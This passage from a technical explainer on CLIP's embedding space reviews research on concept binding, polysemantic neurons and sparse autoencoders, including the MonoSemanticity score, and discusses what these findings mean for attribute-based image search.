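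*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested this with computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. CLIP had to choose the correct label from five. For pictures of one object, the labels were phrases such as "red cube". For pictures of two, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong labels included the swapped phrases "red sphere" and "yellow cube". In a third test, the labels described positions, such as "cube behind sphere". The researchers held some combinations back from training to see whether the models they trained would generalise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the combinations used in training and for those held back. The additive model learns one vector per word and adds the vectors together.

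| Test | CLIP unchanged | CLIP after further training | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 94.2 / 92.4 | 99.0 / 78.5 | 99.8 / 85.2 |
| Two objects | 27.0 / 31.4 | 86.9 / 0.3 | 32.5 / 21.4 |
| Positions | 26.8 / 0.0 | 49.6 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 25.5 |

Guessing among the five labels would score 20%. But in the two-object test, three of the five labels use only words that fit the picture, so a model that recognises every concept but can't tell which colour goes with which shape would be right about a third of the time. CLIP's 31.4% is close to that. Only 1.5% of its errors on the held-out combinations had both the colour and the shape wrong. On the validation set, whose 20,000 examples cover just two combinations, CLIP scored 7.2%, far below even guessing, which suggests that it also favours some words over others regardless of the picture.

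After further training, CLIP almost always rejected the right answer for new combinations of colour and shape. It had apparently learned which phrases were correct during training rather than a general way to match colours with shapes. The additive model, which adds a colour vector to a shape vector, works well for one object, even in new combinations, but barely beats guessing for two. These results fit the idea that embeddings are sums.

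Lewis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's image embeddings behave like a bag of concepts. Their tests compare images with texts, though, so the failure could lie in the image encoder, the text encoder or the match between them. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tried to find out which. They first confirmed that CLIP can hardly distinguish a correct caption from one with the attributes swapped. Then they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that draw flat boundaries between embeddings, to predict the attributes of each object. For example, one probe predicted the colour of the cube and another the colour of the sphere. They kept the encoders fixed and tested the probes on scenes with combinations that did not appear in training.

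| Collection | Choosing the right caption | Probe on images | Probe on texts | Guessing for the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (coloured shapes) | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| PUG:SPARE (animals) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

In PUG:SPAR, attributes depend on whether an animal is on the left or the right, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. Koishigarina and colleagues built PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut, and probe accuracy on images fell only to 0.95.

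These results rule out a pure sum. If the red cube beside the blue sphere had the same embedding as the scene with the colours swapped, a probe for the cube's colour could only guess between the two colours and would be right half the time. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise which attributes are present without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for texts. Both scores are above one half, so the control encoders must have retained some binding, and the text encoder's perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem.

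A small change to the earlier example shows how the probes can succeed where the caption test fails. Add a fifth coordinate to the image embedding, with the value 0.2 for the original scene and −0.2 for the swapped one:

$$(1,1,1,1,0.2)\quad\text{and}\quad(1,1,1,1,-0.2).$$

The cosine similarity of the two scenes is still 0.98, but a probe that reads the fifth coordinate can always tell them apart. Suppose the text encoder also marks the difference, but in a sixth coordinate. The dot product of an image and a caption is then 4 whether the caption is correct or swapped. A linear map that moves the text's sixth coordinate to the fifth raises the correct caption's score to 4.04 and lowers the swapped caption's to 3.96. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a similar linear map on real text embeddings, using captions with the attributes swapped, and report better binding on three collections of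 real photographs. Researchers are still studying how embeddings come to bind concepts, for example in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) and *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026).

In attribute search, a colour subspace therefore describes the colours of the whole scene. Given a picture of the red cube and the blue sphere, a colour search should rate a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere as an almost perfect match. That works for someone who wants the same palette, but finding other red cubes requires information about which colour belongs to which object. The embedding contains this information, but it affects cosine similarity so little that an ordinary projection may leave it out. A probe can use it because training gives weight to even a weak signal.

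### Neurons that serve several concepts

If a head mixes attributes, one might hope to find cleaner units inside the model. The neurons in CLIP's MLPs are the obvious candidates, but they add almost nothing directly to the embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore studied the second-order effect, which a neuron has through later attention heads. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, it is

$$\phi_n^{\,l}(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\big(p_i^{\,l,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{\,l',h}(I)\big)\big(P\,W_{VO}^{\,l',h}\,w^{\,l,n}\big).$$

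Here $p_i^{\,l,n}(I)$ is the neuron's activation at token $i$, and $\alpha_i^{\,l',h}(I)$ is the attention that the class token gives to that token in a later head. The vector $w^{\,l,n}$ is what the neuron adds to a token when its activation is 1. The second bracket doesn't depend on the image, so each later head contributes a fixed vector, and the image only determines how much of it to add.

In OpenAI's smallest vision transformer, ViT-B-32, these effects matter for only a few images per neuron. Gandelsman and colleagues could replace a neuron's effect with its average on about 98% of images with little change in accuracy, but accuracy clearly dropped when they replaced it on the images where it was largest. Each neuron's effects also lie almost along one line in the joint space, even though the neuron acts through many heads. Replacing every effect in a layer with a multiple of a single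 direction per neuron made a negligible difference to accuracy.

A single direction can still stand for more than one concept. The researchers described each neuron by writing its direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings. For neuron 4 of layer 9, the leading words are "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which all fit winter. For neuron 2914, they are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images with the largest effects show both cars and boats, so this neuron is polysemantic. A search with neuron 2914 from a picture of a convertible could return yachts, and a user would struggle to name one attribute that explains the match, except perhaps "luxury vehicle".

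The lists need the same caution as those for heads, since it took up to 128 texts per neuron to bring accuracy close to its original level. A test with generated pictures gives better evidence. For a pair of categories such as dog and deer, Gandelsman and colleagues selected the neurons that contribute most to distinguishing the two, then looked for unrelated words linked to "deer" through those neurons. A language model wrote descriptions of dogs that included these words, and an image generator drew them. CLIP classified 22.7% of these dogs as deer, compared with 0.3% when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs of categories, the rate was between 5.3% and 8.0%. The shared neurons do cause mistakes, though most of the pictures did not lead to the intended misclassification.

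### Splitting the mixture with sparse autoencoders

Superposition is a common explanation for polysemantic neurons. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) starts its analysis of CLIP's joint space from the premise that there are far more objects, attributes and combinations than dimensions.

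For example, suppose a model stores three concepts in a plane, using the directions $(1,0)$, $(-0.5,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,-0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. Each coordinate varies with more than one concept, so both would look polysemantic. If only the first concept is present, the inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the concept exactly. If all three are present at equal strength, their vectors add up to zero and the concepts can't be recovered. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at a time.

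A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions from a model's vectors. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder that one trains while leaving the original model unchanged. For a vector $v$, it computes

$$\phi(v)=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\phi(v)+b.$$

The entries of $\phi(v)$ are called features, and there are usually many more of them than entries in $v$. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. In the simplest version, training minimises

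$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\phi(v)\rVert_1 .$$

The first term requires the features to reconstruct the vector, and the second penalizes using many of them at once. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the $K$ largest features and sets the rest to zero. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) trains TopK autoencoders with added penalties on the number or size of active features, to make the features easier to interpret. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, must reconstruct the vector from its first few features, from a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set.

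Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained such autoencoders on CLIP's ViT-L with ImageNet photographs. They used the class token from four layers or the finished embedding, with between 1 and 64 times as many features as the original vector has entries. To measure whether a feature stands for a single concept, they introduced the MonoSemanticity score. Let $\tilde a_n$ be a feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate model, DINOv2. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by how strongly the feature activates on both:

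$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\ne m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\ne m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}.$$

The paper's formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but only the version above matches the paper's description of a weighted average and allows scores as high as those it reports. Suppose two pictures of parrots have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to a picture of a ruler. A feature that activates only on the two parrots scores 0.8, and one that activates only on one parrot and the ruler scores 0.

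The best original neuron scores only 0.01 in every layer tested. For the finished embedding, a Matryoshka autoencoder with as many features as the embedding has entries reaches 0.82 with its best feature, and one with 64 times as many reaches 1.00. The best of 50,000 features is bound to score high, so the distribution of scores is more informative. In the smaller autoencoder, about 90% of features score higher than the original neurons. Beyond four times the embedding's size, typical scores fall again, although the number of good features keeps growing.

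People largely agreed with the score. Pach and colleagues showed 71 participants two sets of 16 pictures, each containing the pictures that most activated one feature, and asked which set's pictures looked more alike. The majority answer matched the score in 79.0% of 1,000 questions, and in 93.5% of those where the scores differed most.

The features also influence what a text-generating model writes. LLaVA, which receives its images through CLIP, wrote more about pencils in a love poem as the researchers turned up a pencil feature. In a larger test, they set one feature at a time to a high value and asked for a one-word description of an ImageNet photograph. They used CLIP to compare the word with the pictures that activate that feature most. The average similarity was 0.263, compared with 0.211 without the change. For reference, correct category names score 0.283 and random ones 0.185.

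The MonoSemanticity score may favour the wrong features for an attribute search. A feature that activates on every black thing would respond to the black dog, a black car and a black dress. DINOv2 would presumably judge these pictures to be different, so the feature would get a low score even though a colour search needs it. A feature for koalas would score high. The user study has the same bias, because people asked which pictures look more alike will often judge by the objects in them. Some features do encode attribute values, such as the paper's example that responds to polka dots, but ranking features by this score isn't a good way to find them.

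Searching with these features would be straightforward. One would choose a set $S$ of features for colours and score two images by

$$\sum_{k\in S}\phi_k(I)\,\phi_k(I').$$

Pach and colleagues don't test this, so they report no retrieval score for any attribute. The features may be too specific. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for black dogs and another for black cars, but none for black things in general. Each feature may look like a clean concept, but a black dog and a black car would share no active feature and so score zero when compared. This problem seems most likely in very wide autoencoders, which have room for many narrow features.

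The autoencoder also discards part of the embedding. The Matryoshka version reproduces 66.8% of the variance with about 20 active features per image, and only 31.3% with one. CLIP's embedding varies much more with the kind of object than with colour, so when an autoencoder can use only a few features, training strongly favours using them for objects. The Matryoshka version's nested training might help, since the first group has to describe every image with few features and could learn broader concepts. Pach and colleagues leave the relation between broad and specialised concepts to future work.
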